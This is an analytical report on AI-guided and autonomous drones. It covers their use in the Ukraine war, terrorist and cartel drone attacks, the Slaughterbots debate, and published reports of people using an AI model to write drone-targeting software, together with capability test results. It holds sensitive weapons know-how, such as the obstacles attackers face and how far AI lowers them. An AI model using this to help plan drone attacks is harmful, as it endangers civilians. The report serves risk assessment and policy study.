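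This meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody had to approve the final target. The evidence is better here than for the drones near Bakhmut, but the software had very little freedom. It was choosing among a few objects on one site, whereas the Bakhmut drones could reportedly attack anything in an area.

The people who died were apparently not the target. The drone failed to get past a building on its way to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering. Investigators have found no sign that the software was searching for people, and the deaths seem to have resulted from a flight error rather than misidentification.

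It is unclear whether the drone had selected a target before it hit the wall. The Insider reports that it chose a target during the last stretch of its flight, but it crashed before it reached the station, and its computer may not have survived the explosion in readable form. If the software had not yet recognised a tank, the drone was still only navigating when it killed three people. Most headlines went further than the careful description, which is that a drone designed to choose its own final target killed civilians.

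Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses the strike to argue that existing law struggles to hold anyone responsible. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," he writes, and he notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He is right that nobody seems to have intended these three deaths. But according to The Insider, the operators also chose the place, sending an explosive drone to a named petrol station in an inhabited city, in the morning, to blow up fuel tanks. That decision endangered people whether or not software chose the tank.

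A human pilot might have flown round the building, but might also have reached the station and set fire to the propane, which could have killed more people. The strike is good evidence that an army will send a drone that nobody can call off into a city, but little evidence of whether software chooses targets better or worse than people do.

The case also shows that such a drone can use ordinary computing hardware. An Nvidia spokesperson described the modules to Gizmodo as "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups". The company does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do, and it told reporters that it cannot track each one after sale. The rest of the operation was far beyond consumer-grade. Russia had a mass-produced aircraft, could accept losing several at a time, and had been running tests over Zaporizhzhia since May, according to Ukrainian officials.

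### How common is each level of control?

There are no good public figures for how many drones operate at each level of control, so any answer has to rely on descriptions by officials, journalists and specialists. These descriptions agree fairly well about the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 the Ukrainian news site Korrespondent.net reported that a great many drones had autopilots and that both sides used recognition software, but that there was almost no fully autonomous hunting for targets. Meduza reported in August that both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish an attack on a target that an operator had already chosen, and that they were still experimenting with anything beyond that.

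| Level of control | Use in the war in Ukraine by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pilot flies throughout | The norm for FPV drones until about 2024, and probably still very common |
| Software holds a course | Very common |
| Terminal guidance | Large-scale use by both sides, and growing |
| Autonomous target selection | Tests by both sides, with two reported fatal cases |

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting from the start of the year, describes growing front-line use of drones that can complete an attack without their operator. By August, Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) treated AI in the last stage of a human-planned strike as routine.

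*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) suggests that autonomous target selection has spread further than the table indicates. It said on 3 July that Russia had begun "mass-deploying" an autonomous version of the Molniya. Korrespondent.net's report on the same drone that day was much more cautious. It said that Beskrestnov, whose photograph illustrated Zakharchenko's article, considered his conclusions preliminary, and that nobody had publicly confirmed mass use of full autonomy. The later investigation supports the cautious account, since it described an experimental system and a group of about six drones. Russia makes the Molniya in large numbers, but that doesn't mean most of them choose their own targets.

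Ukraine has been running its own trials in Russian-occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from these trials had been reported by late August. Some other Ukrainian systems may be less autonomous than they sound. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes three drones that flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves. If a person had already chosen the position, the drones did not select the target.

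There may have been other cases that nobody recognised, because a drone that works properly destroys most of the evidence. Investigators learned so much about the Zaporizhzhia drones partly because several failed to explode. Still, Castellanos-Jankiewicz cited only the killings near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia when he argued for a treaty in mid-November 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss one, although he had every reason to mention any others he knew of.

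Armies probably prefer terminal guidance because it already deals with jamming, their most pressing problem. Letting software choose the target as well gains them less, and near the front it endangers their own soldiers because the software can't reliably tell the two sides apart. That risk largely disappears when an army attacks a city far behind enemy lines, where it has no troops, and a video link is also harder to maintain over that distance. An army that doesn't mind killing civilians therefore has the most to gain from autonomous targeting in such cities, where most people are civilians.

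The ICRC told governments in August 2021 that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, in areas without civilians and under close human supervision. But the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia were looking for propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and nobody was supervising them.

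## What drone attacks and plots have been recorded outside war zones?

Most of the recorded drone attacks that have hurt people outside war zones took place in Mexico, where criminal groups bomb soldiers, police and villages. Drones have killed people there, but there is no reliable count of deaths. Political extremists have used armed drones far less often. In nine prominent cases since 2011, attackers got armed drones into the air only twice, and those drones killed nobody. There is no public evidence that any of these attackers used AI guidance.

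### Attacks and plots with political motives

The first eight cases in the table appear in Paterson and Khalil's brief on domestic extremists. The ninth, a plot against a martial arts show at the White House, became known after they published it.

| Case | Who, and what they did or allegedly planned | How far it got, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2011 | Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who supported al-Qaeda, planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol | FBI agents posing as al-Qaeda members arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received 17 years in prison |
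| Caracas, 2018 | People linked to defectors from Venezuela's military tried to kill President Nicolás Maduro | Two drones exploded during a military parade and injured seven soldiers, but not Maduro |
| Baghdad, 2021 | Insurgents tried to kill Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, at his home | The explosion injured several guards. Kadhimi survived |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | A PhD student built a drone for Islamic State | Police arrested him before anyone used it, and a jury convicted him |
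| Phoenix, 2024 | A teenager inspired by Islamic State allegedly planned to attack a Pride parade | Police arrested him before the parade |
| Nashville, 2024 | A man allegedly planned to destroy an electricity facility | The FBI, which had undercover staff in contact with him, arrested him when he thought he was about to launch |
| Belgium, 2025 | Suspected jihadists allegedly planned to attack elected officials | Police detained three people and found a device that did not yet work |
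| Queensland, 2025 | Seven people allegedly had explosives, homemade guns and a bomb mounted on a drone | Police arrested them in a counter-terrorism operation |
| White House, 2026 | Eight men allegedly planned to attack a martial arts show with drones and guns | The FBI arrested five of them around the time of the show and the others later |

The attackers in Caracas and Baghdad each got drones close to a national leader but failed to kill him. They probably had more support than a lone extremist would. The Caracas group had military connections, and Iran-backed militias were suspected in Baghdad, although none claimed responsibility. A Venezuelan court convicted 17 people in 2022, but the country's courts were not independent of the president, who was the target, so the verdicts are weak evidence of who was responsible.

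Two of the American cases are better evidence of the suspects' intent than of their ability to carry out an attack. Undercover FBI staff supplied Ferdaus with his explosives and kept control of them, and prosecutors said the public was never in danger. Undercover staff were also involved in the Nashville case well before the arrest. Both men apparently meant to go through with an attack, but nobody can know whether they would have obtained working explosives from anyone else.

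The Queensland group may have been closer to having a usable weapon, since police reported finding a bomb already mounted on a drone. The group's intentions are less clear, because Paterson and Khalil describe the case in one place as a plot to use an explosive drone and in another as the possession of weapons, and they name no target. They credit the arrests to the Australian Federal Police, which also funded the project that produced their brief. The funding is no reason to doubt that the arrests happened, but an independent account would be useful.

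Brenton Tarrant, the deadliest attacker among Paterson and Khalil's domestic cases, used a drone only to observe his targets before he shot 51 people dead at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. One of the two men who tried to assassinate Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign also used a drone for reconnaissance. Including such cases rightly makes drones look more common in terrorism, but the attackers killed with guns.

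### The plot against the White House show

The FBI learned on 10 June 2026 of a possible attack on an Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) mixed martial arts show, which was held on the South Lawn of the White House on 14 June. Agents arrested five men that weekend in Ohio, Missouri, Nebraska and California. According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, the group planned to set off explosive drones to make the crowd leave and then shoot officials as they fled.

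By 9 July a grand jury had indicted eight men, aged 19 to 32, from six states. Prosecutors allege that the men meant to kill the president, the vice-president, Israel's prime minister and others. The charges are conspiracy to support terrorists and conspiracy to murder, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men* (2026).

The drones seem to have been the least advanced part of the plan. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, found no confirmed explosive drone in the first criminal complaints. One man had allegedly written that he had a single drone and was working on more. Another was allegedly still asking the group to contribute money for drones and explosives a week before the show. Agents did, however, seize rifles, pistols and ammunition from several of the men's homes.

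The later indictment alleges that the men conspired to provide explosives and drones, among other things. This doesn't mean that agents found finished weapons.

Goldenberg (2026), in *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore*, saw the arrests as evidence of growing gaps in police training and drone detection. DroneXL rejected both that kind of alarm and the view that a few men with one drone had never been a danger. It pointed out that investigators had stopped the plot without drone sensors, and that gunmen could have killed people whether or not the drones worked. DroneXL's reading seems to fit the filings better. The case is a reason to take such groups seriously, but it is weak evidence for buying any particular counter-drone system.

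The federal prosecutor in Ohio said it was "never going to be clear" what would have happened, but thought it likely that at least one person would have driven to Washington. A lawyer for one defendant spoke of his client's "naivety, lack of sophistication, and judgment". According to the Associated Press's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026), that defendant and another pleaded not guilty on 16 July. The judge set their trial for 14 September, so the allegations had not yet been tested in court.

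### Criminal groups in Mexico

Mexican criminal groups now routinely attack with drones. In an early case, in April 2021, a Jalisco cartel's drone injured two police officers, according to the Crime in America blog post *How Long Before Criminals Start Attacking Cops With Drones?* *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (Zarate, 2026) reports a study that identified about 220 incidents involving organised crime and drones between 2021 and 2025, with attacks in 17 of Mexico's 32 states.

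Sainz (2026), in *Más de mil ataques con drones en México*, gives a much higher total of more than a thousand attacks in Mexico, and says that groups using modified commercial drones constantly attack troops, police and civilians. The two figures may be compatible. One researcher might record a morning's bombardment of a village as a single incident, while another counts every explosion. A study that relies on published reports would also miss attacks in places that journalists rarely reach.

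It can be hard to tell how many drones were used even in a single attack. In November 2026, attackers used drones against security forces in the mountains of Chihuahua, in northern Mexico. The headline of Estrada (2026), *Atacan con siete drones explosivos a fuerzas de seguridad*, refers to seven explosive drones, but the state's security ministry had reported at least seven explosives dropped from drones. One drone can make several trips, so the attackers may have had far fewer than seven.

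The victims are often villagers whose land a criminal group wants to control. In July 2026, bombs began falling at six in the morning on Guajes de Ayala, a cluster of rural communities in the state of Guerrero. Residents had warned the authorities for weeks about the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana. *A Mexican village warned of a cartel offensive during the World Cup* (Janetsky, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman hiding in an abandoned clinic with 70 other women, children and elderly people while the cartel fought the community's own armed guards outside.

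Drones can also drive people from their homes even when they kill no one, and a tally of deaths leaves out those who flee. About 70 families fled the community of Cinco Llagas, in the Sierra Tarahumara, after drone bomb attacks that same month, according to Coria (2026), in *Ataques con drones bomba hacen huir a 70 familias en la Tarahumara*. The Sierra Tarahumara is not legally a war zone, but the families' experience resembles that of villagers near the front in Ukraine.

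Mexico's army acknowledged in August 2024 that criminals' drones had killed some of its soldiers. A full death toll from such attacks would be hard to compile, partly because drones and gunmen often attack together, as they did at Guajes de Ayala, and a list of the dead may not record which killed each victim. The total could be a few dozen or considerably more, and the public evidence doesn't allow a better estimate.

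It is also unclear whether the problem is getting worse. In October 2026 the defence minister, Ricardo Trevilla Trejo, acknowledged that drone attacks were a national threat but said they had declined. Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* notes that he gave no figures and did not specify the period, so nobody can check the claim. He may be right, but he is responsible for stopping the attacks and has an interest in reporting progress.

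Criminals elsewhere have copied the method. Gang members in Rio de Janeiro used drones to drop explosives on police during a raid in October 2025. Among countries not at war, Mexico still has by far the longest public record of such attacks by criminals.

### Illegal flights over American crowds

American police have no comparable attacks to count, so they count illegal flights. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank that studies policing, published several such counts in its September 2026 report, *A Clear and Present Danger*. The report drew on a May meeting of police leaders, federal officials and companies, and on answers from 269 police agencies. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police, supports the report's series, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026).

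The largest figure comes from PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), which reports that New York police recorded about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month in June and July of the previous year. The figure covers only those two summer months, when people probably fly more. New York also bans nearly all take-offs and landings without a permit, so a tourist filming the skyline from a park adds to the total. SmarterArticles argues that the figure largely reflects a mismatch between a near-total ban and the large number of cheap camera drones in the city.

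The stadium figures are more relevant to the risk of an attack on a crowd. The National Football League counted 2,800 drone incursions into the no-fly zones around its games in the 2025 season, roughly ten per game. During the football World Cup in June and July 2026, officers seized more than 700 drones near stadiums and fan festivals in the 11 American host cities. The FBI detected about 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones, according to *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026).

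According to the same PERF report, none of the seized drones was armed, and the United States had not experienced even the small drone attacks that have injured people in other countries. PERF also wrote that nobody had been charged over the World Cup flights, although at least one pilot in the Dallas area has since reportedly faced federal charges.

Most of the pilots had apparently just ignored or misunderstood the rules. Micheal Torphy, an FBI official who works on drones, told the police leaders that Remote ID would catch only the "careless and clueless", but these made up "about 99.5 percent of people that we encounter". Law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald during the tournament that the pilots they had cited were hobbyists with no apparent wish to hurt anyone.

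Torphy's percentage seems to be a rule of thumb rather than a study finding. If it applied to the 1,600 drones detected at the World Cup, about eight would have had pilots who knew what they were doing. Those pilots wouldn't necessarily be violent. They could be smugglers, or people willing to risk a fine to film a match.

CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* argues that "volume is not danger" and that the defences exist for the rare pilot who means harm. Thousands of harmless flights make that pilot harder to notice, which is a reasonable argument for better detection. Unarmed drones can also cause expensive disruption for travellers, as when sightings closed London's Gatwick airport in 2018. But the number of illegal flights is very weak evidence of how many people want to attack a crowd.

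### Did any attacker use AI guidance?

Probably none of the attackers or suspects in the nine political cases used AI guidance. Paterson and Khalil don't attribute it to any of the eight they describe. Several of the cases happened before small computers that can recognise objects became cheap and widely available. Ferdaus planned to rely on satellite navigation, which can steer an aircraft to a fixed place but can't recognise anything there. The men accused of the White House plot allegedly assigned some members to operate drones, so they seem to have expected people to fly them.

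The evidence from Mexico is less complete because there are many attacks and few have published forensic investigations. Some use of terminal guidance could have gone unnoticed, as in Ukraine. DroneXL describes Mexican cartels using FPV attack drones, which a pilot normally controls, and the routine bombing of villages doesn't require anything more advanced.

The warnings about AI mostly concern future attacks. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reported some of them the day before the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The New York Times also emphasised AI when it covered PERF's report that month, though PERF had written little about it. Chuck Wexler, who runs PERF, mentioned in his foreword that some drones used in Ukraine were guided by AI, a method that leaves police with less of a radio signal to intercept. That is a good reason to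 worry about future attacks, but the evidence comes from a war between two armies.

### Estimating risk from so few attacks

At a similar PERF meeting in 2019, a senior New York police official said that drones kept him up at night. In May 2026, Wexler wrote that an attack in the United States was "only a matter of time". The seven years without one do not necessarily discredit the warning, and we can calculate how much they rule out.

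Seven years without a drone attack that injured people in the United States is strong evidence that such attacks happen less than once a year on average. If they happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about one in a thousand. If they averaged one every five years, the chance would be about one in four, so the record doesn't rule out occasional attacks.

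The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same. Drones have become cheaper and easier to fly since 2019, and anyone can now watch thousands of videos of soldiers using them to kill. These changes are the best argument for Wexler's view, because they mean the early years may be a poor guide to the next few. The World Cup seizures add little to that argument.

The rate of foiled plots is even harder to estimate. Paterson and Khalil write that violent plots using drones have increased sharply over the past five years. Their brief names six attacks or plots with armed drones from 2021 to 2025, compared with two in the previous ten years. An increase is plausible, especially as the FBI said in 2022 that it was tracking several such plots, some of which may never have become public. But there are too few cases to measure the increase, and police who are looking for drones will find more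 plots that involve them.

The plots that become public are also unrepresentative. People who lose interest or can't get a drone to work usually leave no trace. Police may be more likely to catch people who discuss their plans online, as the men accused of the White House plot allegedly did, than more careful plotters, who might be more dangerous. There may be very few careful plotters, though, since a successful attack would be hard to hide and none has been reported in the United States.

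Police also try to make arrests before a weapon is ready, so nearly every foiled plot looks amateurish afterwards, even if it might have succeeded. But many people who plan an attack can't carry it out, so not every foiled plot would have become a massacre. The attackers in Caracas and Baghdad, whom nobody stopped in advance, had more support than most of the suspects in the other cases and still missed their main targets.

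The evidence from Mexico is much firmer because attacks there have happened many times. They show that a group can keep hurting people with modified commercial drones without a state's support. But the groups responsible have money, many members and territory where the police seldom interfere. If they lose a drone, they can work out what went wrong and send another the next day, whereas a person acting alone in Phoenix or Antwerp would probably get only one attempt.

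## How much does AI change what a small group or one person could do?

AI probably helps an armed group with plenty of drones and few trained pilots more than it helps a person acting alone. Specialists have argued about this since 2017, when a short film showed terrorists committing mass murder with tiny drones that needed no pilot.

### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, released the short film *Slaughterbots* to draw attention to the risks of autonomous weapons. In the story, armies develop miniature drones that can find and kill people by themselves. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones and kill people all over the world.

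Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the most prominent defender of the film's premise. He suggested that a single person with such weapons could kill many thousands, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. His argument is mainly about how many drones a group can use at once. A drone flown by hand occupies a pilot, so a small group can use only a few. If software flies the drones and picks the targets, the group can use as many as it can obtain.

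Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that December. He called the film "very much science fiction" in an extract published by his Washington think tank, CNAS (2017), though he accepted that the technology existed. Mind Matters (2018) lists the four assumptions he objected to: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

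Russell and several colleagues answered that an arms race in autonomous weapons would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to groups without such ties. They still thought these weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", as *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes them. In a further reply, which CNAS (2018) also excerpted, Scharre observed that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions would react.

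Soon after non-state actors attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones, Scharre (2018) wrote in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that he expected more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy. He did not expect them to reach a scale that anyone could reasonably call mass destruction.

So far Scharre's forecast has held up better than the film. Attacks have grown, and Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in October 2023, according to Paterson and Khalil. However, there is no well-documented case of a non-state group killing anyone with a drone that chose its own target, and no such group has come near mass destruction with drones of any kind. But Scharre was probably too dismissive of some of the film's assumptions. Governments now make small lethal drones by the million, although only as ordinary weapons, and Iran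 has supplied drones to armed groups it supports.

Russell (2022) later wrote, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, that a few home-made autonomous drones would not be very different from a few piloted ones, which armed groups could already use. He thought the worst attacks with either kind might cause hundreds of casualties instead of dozens, and that assassinations might become more of a problem. He mainly feared a group with huge numbers of drones.

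A small group would find it hardest to manage huge numbers of drones. Software can replace the pilots, but someone still has to obtain, store and arm every drone. In an online exchange from about 2020 over the article *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic argued that hundreds of thousands of purpose-built drones would be hard even for industry to supply, and far beyond a non-state actor. The article's defender agreed that smaller states were by far the greater risk for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, but added that weapons sold to states can end up with other groups.

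### Is the software already good enough?

Choussat, who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, returned to the argument in July 2026. He claims that a drone needs less capable software to kill indiscriminately than to fight in a battle, because it doesn't have to tell enemies from friends or cope with an army's decoys and defences.

That is probably right about the software. But attackers who don't mind who dies also have the least use for AI, because almost any weapon will do. Several readers made this point when Choussat posted the article on LessWrong, an online forum, and said these attackers had simpler and cheaper means. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, makes a similar argument about cost, although it describes a mass-casualty drone attack as plausible.

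Choussat replied that drones could threaten far more people than other weapons of the same size, and that their shock value might attract terrorists who had easier options. He has a point about motives, since the men accused of planning to attack the White House show allegedly wanted drones although they already had guns. But attackers who want drones don't necessarily need AI to fly them. In Ukraine, the clearest benefit of AI is that more attacks succeed when the other side is jamming the radio link, and it may not help as much where there is no jamming.

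Other readers thought most terrorist groups would fail at the engineering. They argued that it would take repeated testing and skilled people, whom such groups rarely have, and that an expensive programme is hard to keep secret. Choussat agreed that terrorists would not be the first to get this technology. He expects armies to turn autonomous drones into cheap, standard products, which other groups could then smuggle or receive from a sponsor, as they do with guns. This is more plausible than terrorists building the drones themselves, but it weakens the claim in his title that such weapons "Don't Need Any New Technology". They may need no new science, but small groups would have to wait for someone else to make the finished product.

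In their brief on domestic extremists, Paterson and Khalil list AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that make it easier to turn a drone into a weapon, and say that AI reduces the skill an operator needs. They also say that developing autonomous navigation takes specialist knowledge. These claims are consistent because using software is much easier than writing it. The owner of a cheap camera drone can switch on its follow-me mode without knowing how it works, but would struggle to make the drone do something its manufacturer never intended. Paterson and Khalil think 3D printing is a more realistic aid for extremists with little money, because printers are easy to buy and hobbyists share their designs.

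### What spreads from armies to other groups

States have already shown that much of this can work. The US Defense Department demonstrated an unarmed swarm of more than 100 very small drones in 2016, and the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently built to choose its own final target. In June 2025 Ukrainian special forces attacked five Russian airbases with 117 small quadcopters. HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* reports a US estimate that they damaged 20 aircraft, destroying 10 of them.

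Paterson and Khalil call that operation a blueprint for attacks outside war zones as well. The idea is easy to copy, and its success is widely known. But a state's special forces planned the operation, with the people, money and explosives of an army at war. A small group could buy a similar quadcopter much more easily than it could assemble those resources.

Ideas probably spread fastest. Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage describe the war in Ukraine as an "innovation hub" that creates opportunities for violent extremists, in an article introduced by the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor*. Software can spread almost as quickly. Russell thought in 2022 that once somebody had adapted a consumer drone's software for killing, it would inevitably spread around the world. Four years later, no non-state group is publicly known to have used such software to choose a target in an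 attack. The code may have spread unnoticed, especially in wars where nobody examines the wreckage, but having it is apparently not enough to carry out such an attack.

Equipment and training more often come from a sponsor or an ally. Iran supported the drone programmes of Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. The Houthis have since helped al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen obtain commercial quadcopters, which it used to drop munitions on southern separatists, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rebel group, set up its own drone factories before it overthrew the Assad government in December 2024.

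These groups had territory or powerful allies, usually both. Copying Ukraine's most advanced methods also takes money, technical skill, infrastructure and custom software, according to the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*.

Islamic State was using drones for reconnaissance in 2014, about two years before its pilots bombed troops in Mosul. If terminal guidance spreads at a similar pace, some insurgent armies will have it within a few years of its large-scale use in Ukraine, and a few may have it already. But one example is a poor basis for a forecast, and Islamic State was copying simpler technology.

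### Skill, explosives, testing and secrecy

In *The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues found that drones had helped terrorists strike precisely and cause disruption more than kill large numbers of people. The obstacles include the skill needed to convert a drone, access to munitions, the limited harm drones can currently do and the risk that operators expose themselves. They concluded that the factors helping terrorists, such as easy access to drones and contacts with other groups, were outpacing these obstacles.

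AI affects some of these obstacles much more than others. It can clearly reduce the skill needed to fly a drone, and AI models that write code can reduce the skill needed to program one. But guidance software doesn't provide explosives, which the man who plotted to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol got from undercover FBI staff.

Testing is also difficult, because a team can do only part of it in a computer simulation and eventually has to fly the drone to find out what goes wrong. Islamic State could do this because it operated in lawless parts of Iraq and Syria, and International Policy Digest's *Terrorists and the Weaponization of Drones* attributes much of its drone programme's early success to those conditions. Someone planning an attack at home would have to test where neighbours or police might notice.

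AI's effect on secrecy is less clear. An AI model might replace an accomplice who could have gone to the police, but the company that runs the model could notice what the user is doing. More ambitious plans would still involve more drones and more tests, which would give investigators more to find.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that AI companies pay too little attention to conventional attacks. Terrorists often fail because they are incompetent or badly organised, and he thinks AI could help them with both problems. He notes that police called the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. He also reports that Islamic State members have asked AI for help with remote-controlled vehicles.

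Brobst is right that general advice from AI could matter more than any drone software, because it can help with every part of a plan. His main historical comparison, between the bombings in Oklahoma City in 1995 and Boston in 2013, is less convincing. He attributes the difference in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, but the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, as he says himself, and reading instructions is a poor substitute for that. A chatbot should be a better substitute than a manual because it can answer questions as problems arise, but nobody has measured how much better.

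### What AI companies have found

The most detailed public evidence about AI models and drone software comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude for work related to conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably of freelance developers, began using Claude in May 2026 to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. They intended the drones to choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with it. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state, but could not verify the developers' claim that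 they had government funding. It banned the accounts it had linked to the team and used its findings to improve its safeguards.

This is the closest public evidence that a handful of people outside government can use a general-purpose AI model to work on drones that choose their own targets. But Anthropic says the people developing weapons in its report already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude seems to have done work that would otherwise have required more programmers, which helps a small team of engineers much more than someone who can't judge the code.

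The group in Yemen was working on rockets and missiles. It used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic had blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests, and banned the accounts it found. Good software help doesn't guarantee a working weapon, but a group that can test again the following week may still build one.

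Anthropic also reported that hackers it linked to Russian state espionage had stolen a complete software kit for a drone vision system. Russia has its own drone industry and access to the same free programs as everyone else. If its spies still thought the kit worth stealing, good drone vision software is probably harder to make than one would guess from the free programs.

Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant, and it can see only what people do with its own models. It also chose to report the cases it considers most notable, so the six cases are weak evidence of how common such work is. But Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying that its models are much better at optimising drone software than those of a year earlier. The company's tests of its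 models' abilities support this.

In the first set of tests, models had to write software that steered a simulated quadcopter to an already selected vehicle. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that Opus 5, the best performer, hit a parked, easily visible vehicle in 80 per cent of attempts and a moving one in 47 per cent. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model that users can download and run themselves, the figures were 15 and 1.6 per cent. None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or trying to escape. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 succeeded in only a fifth of its 540 attempts.

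Anthropic considers these scores a minimum, because a human partner could correct many of the models' mistakes. But all the flights were simulated, and the tests did not measure how much a model would help a real attacker. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Kimi K3's weakness is reassuring only for now, because downloadable models keep improving and their developers can't ban people who run them privately.

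A second project used a real, unarmed drone. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes how Andon Labs, which tests AI models, asked 15 of them to write software that would make a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. In its best runs, Fable 5, the best model, matched or beat the standard set by Andon's staff on four of the five parts of the task. On average, it did so on only three. It could not map the office accurately enough to fly between rooms, and once steered the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

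Andon's staff did complete the whole task using AI coding tools. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, which suggests that the specialist knowledge Paterson and Khalil describe is becoming less of an obstacle. But the task was much easier than an attack, since the drone only flew slowly around a single office, and AI experts with a laboratory and plenty of time are not typical of the people in the police files.

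### A graded answer

The table gives a judgement of what four kinds of attacker could do with small drones in late 2026, and how much of that depends on AI.

| Attacker | What it can probably do now | How much AI adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Attack with huge numbers of piloted and terminally guided drones, and with a few that choose their own targets | A great deal | Unreliable recognition and the danger to their own troops |
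| Insurgent armies | Attack repeatedly with piloted drones, and adopt terminal guidance if they have a sponsor or skilled engineers | Potentially a lot | Supplies, training and access to good software |
| Criminal groups | Attack repeatedly with piloted drones where they control territory | Little so far, possibly more later | Little need for AI while piloted drones work |
| Lone attackers and small cells | Attempt an attack with one or a few piloted drones, with a high chance of failure | Little beyond easier flying | Explosives, testing and secrecy |

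The judgement about states is the most certain because armies have already done these things. Insurgent armies stand to gain the most from now on. They face jamming, lose trained pilots and can often get more drones than people to fly them, so software that replaces some of a pilot's skill would solve a problem they already have. A sponsor could also give them a system they could never have developed themselves.

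Criminal groups in Mexico have the money to hire engineers and can probably afford better guidance for their drones, but they have less reason to want it than the soldiers in Ukraine. They would have the same reason if the Mexican army began jamming their drones effectively.

The estimate for lone attackers is the least certain, because there have been few attempts and the police stopped most of them early. AI models will probably make the programming easier each year, but they will help much less with the explosives. A lone attacker with thousands of autonomous drones, as in *Slaughterbots*, is still far-fetched.

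These grades could change quickly if armies began mass-producing drones that choose their own targets. Some would be lost, stolen, sold or given away, and whoever got them would need neither a programmer nor a pilot. That would change what small groups could do much more than another improvement in the models' test scores would.

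## Why would a disaster bring regulation when warnings do not?

A disaster puts more pressure on governments than a warning about deaths that may never happen, because it produces victims, news coverage and voters who want to know why nobody prevented it. Many people therefore expect governments to regulate a dangerous technology only after a catastrophe. Political scientists have found some truth in this, but also that many disasters change nothing and some lead to looser rules.

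### The argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a disaster, the harm is hypothetical, or spread so thinly that few people make it their main concern.
2. The companies and users who would pay for a new rule know who they are, and they organise against it.
3. Politicians therefore gain little by acting on a warning.
4. A disaster makes the harm visible and gives it victims whom the public can name.
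5. Politicians then gain more by acting than by waiting.
6. Governments will therefore regulate after a disaster and not before.

The argument is more plausible as a claim that a disaster makes regulation much more likely. Taken literally, its conclusion is that regulation requires a disaster and always follows one, which is too strong.

Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, uses the term "policy regret" in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret* (2014) to describe limited public pressure for reform before an extreme event, followed by strong calls for it. In a later chapter, Bennear gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which a commission found that the levee system was designed for "standard" hurricanes but not for the most severe ones.

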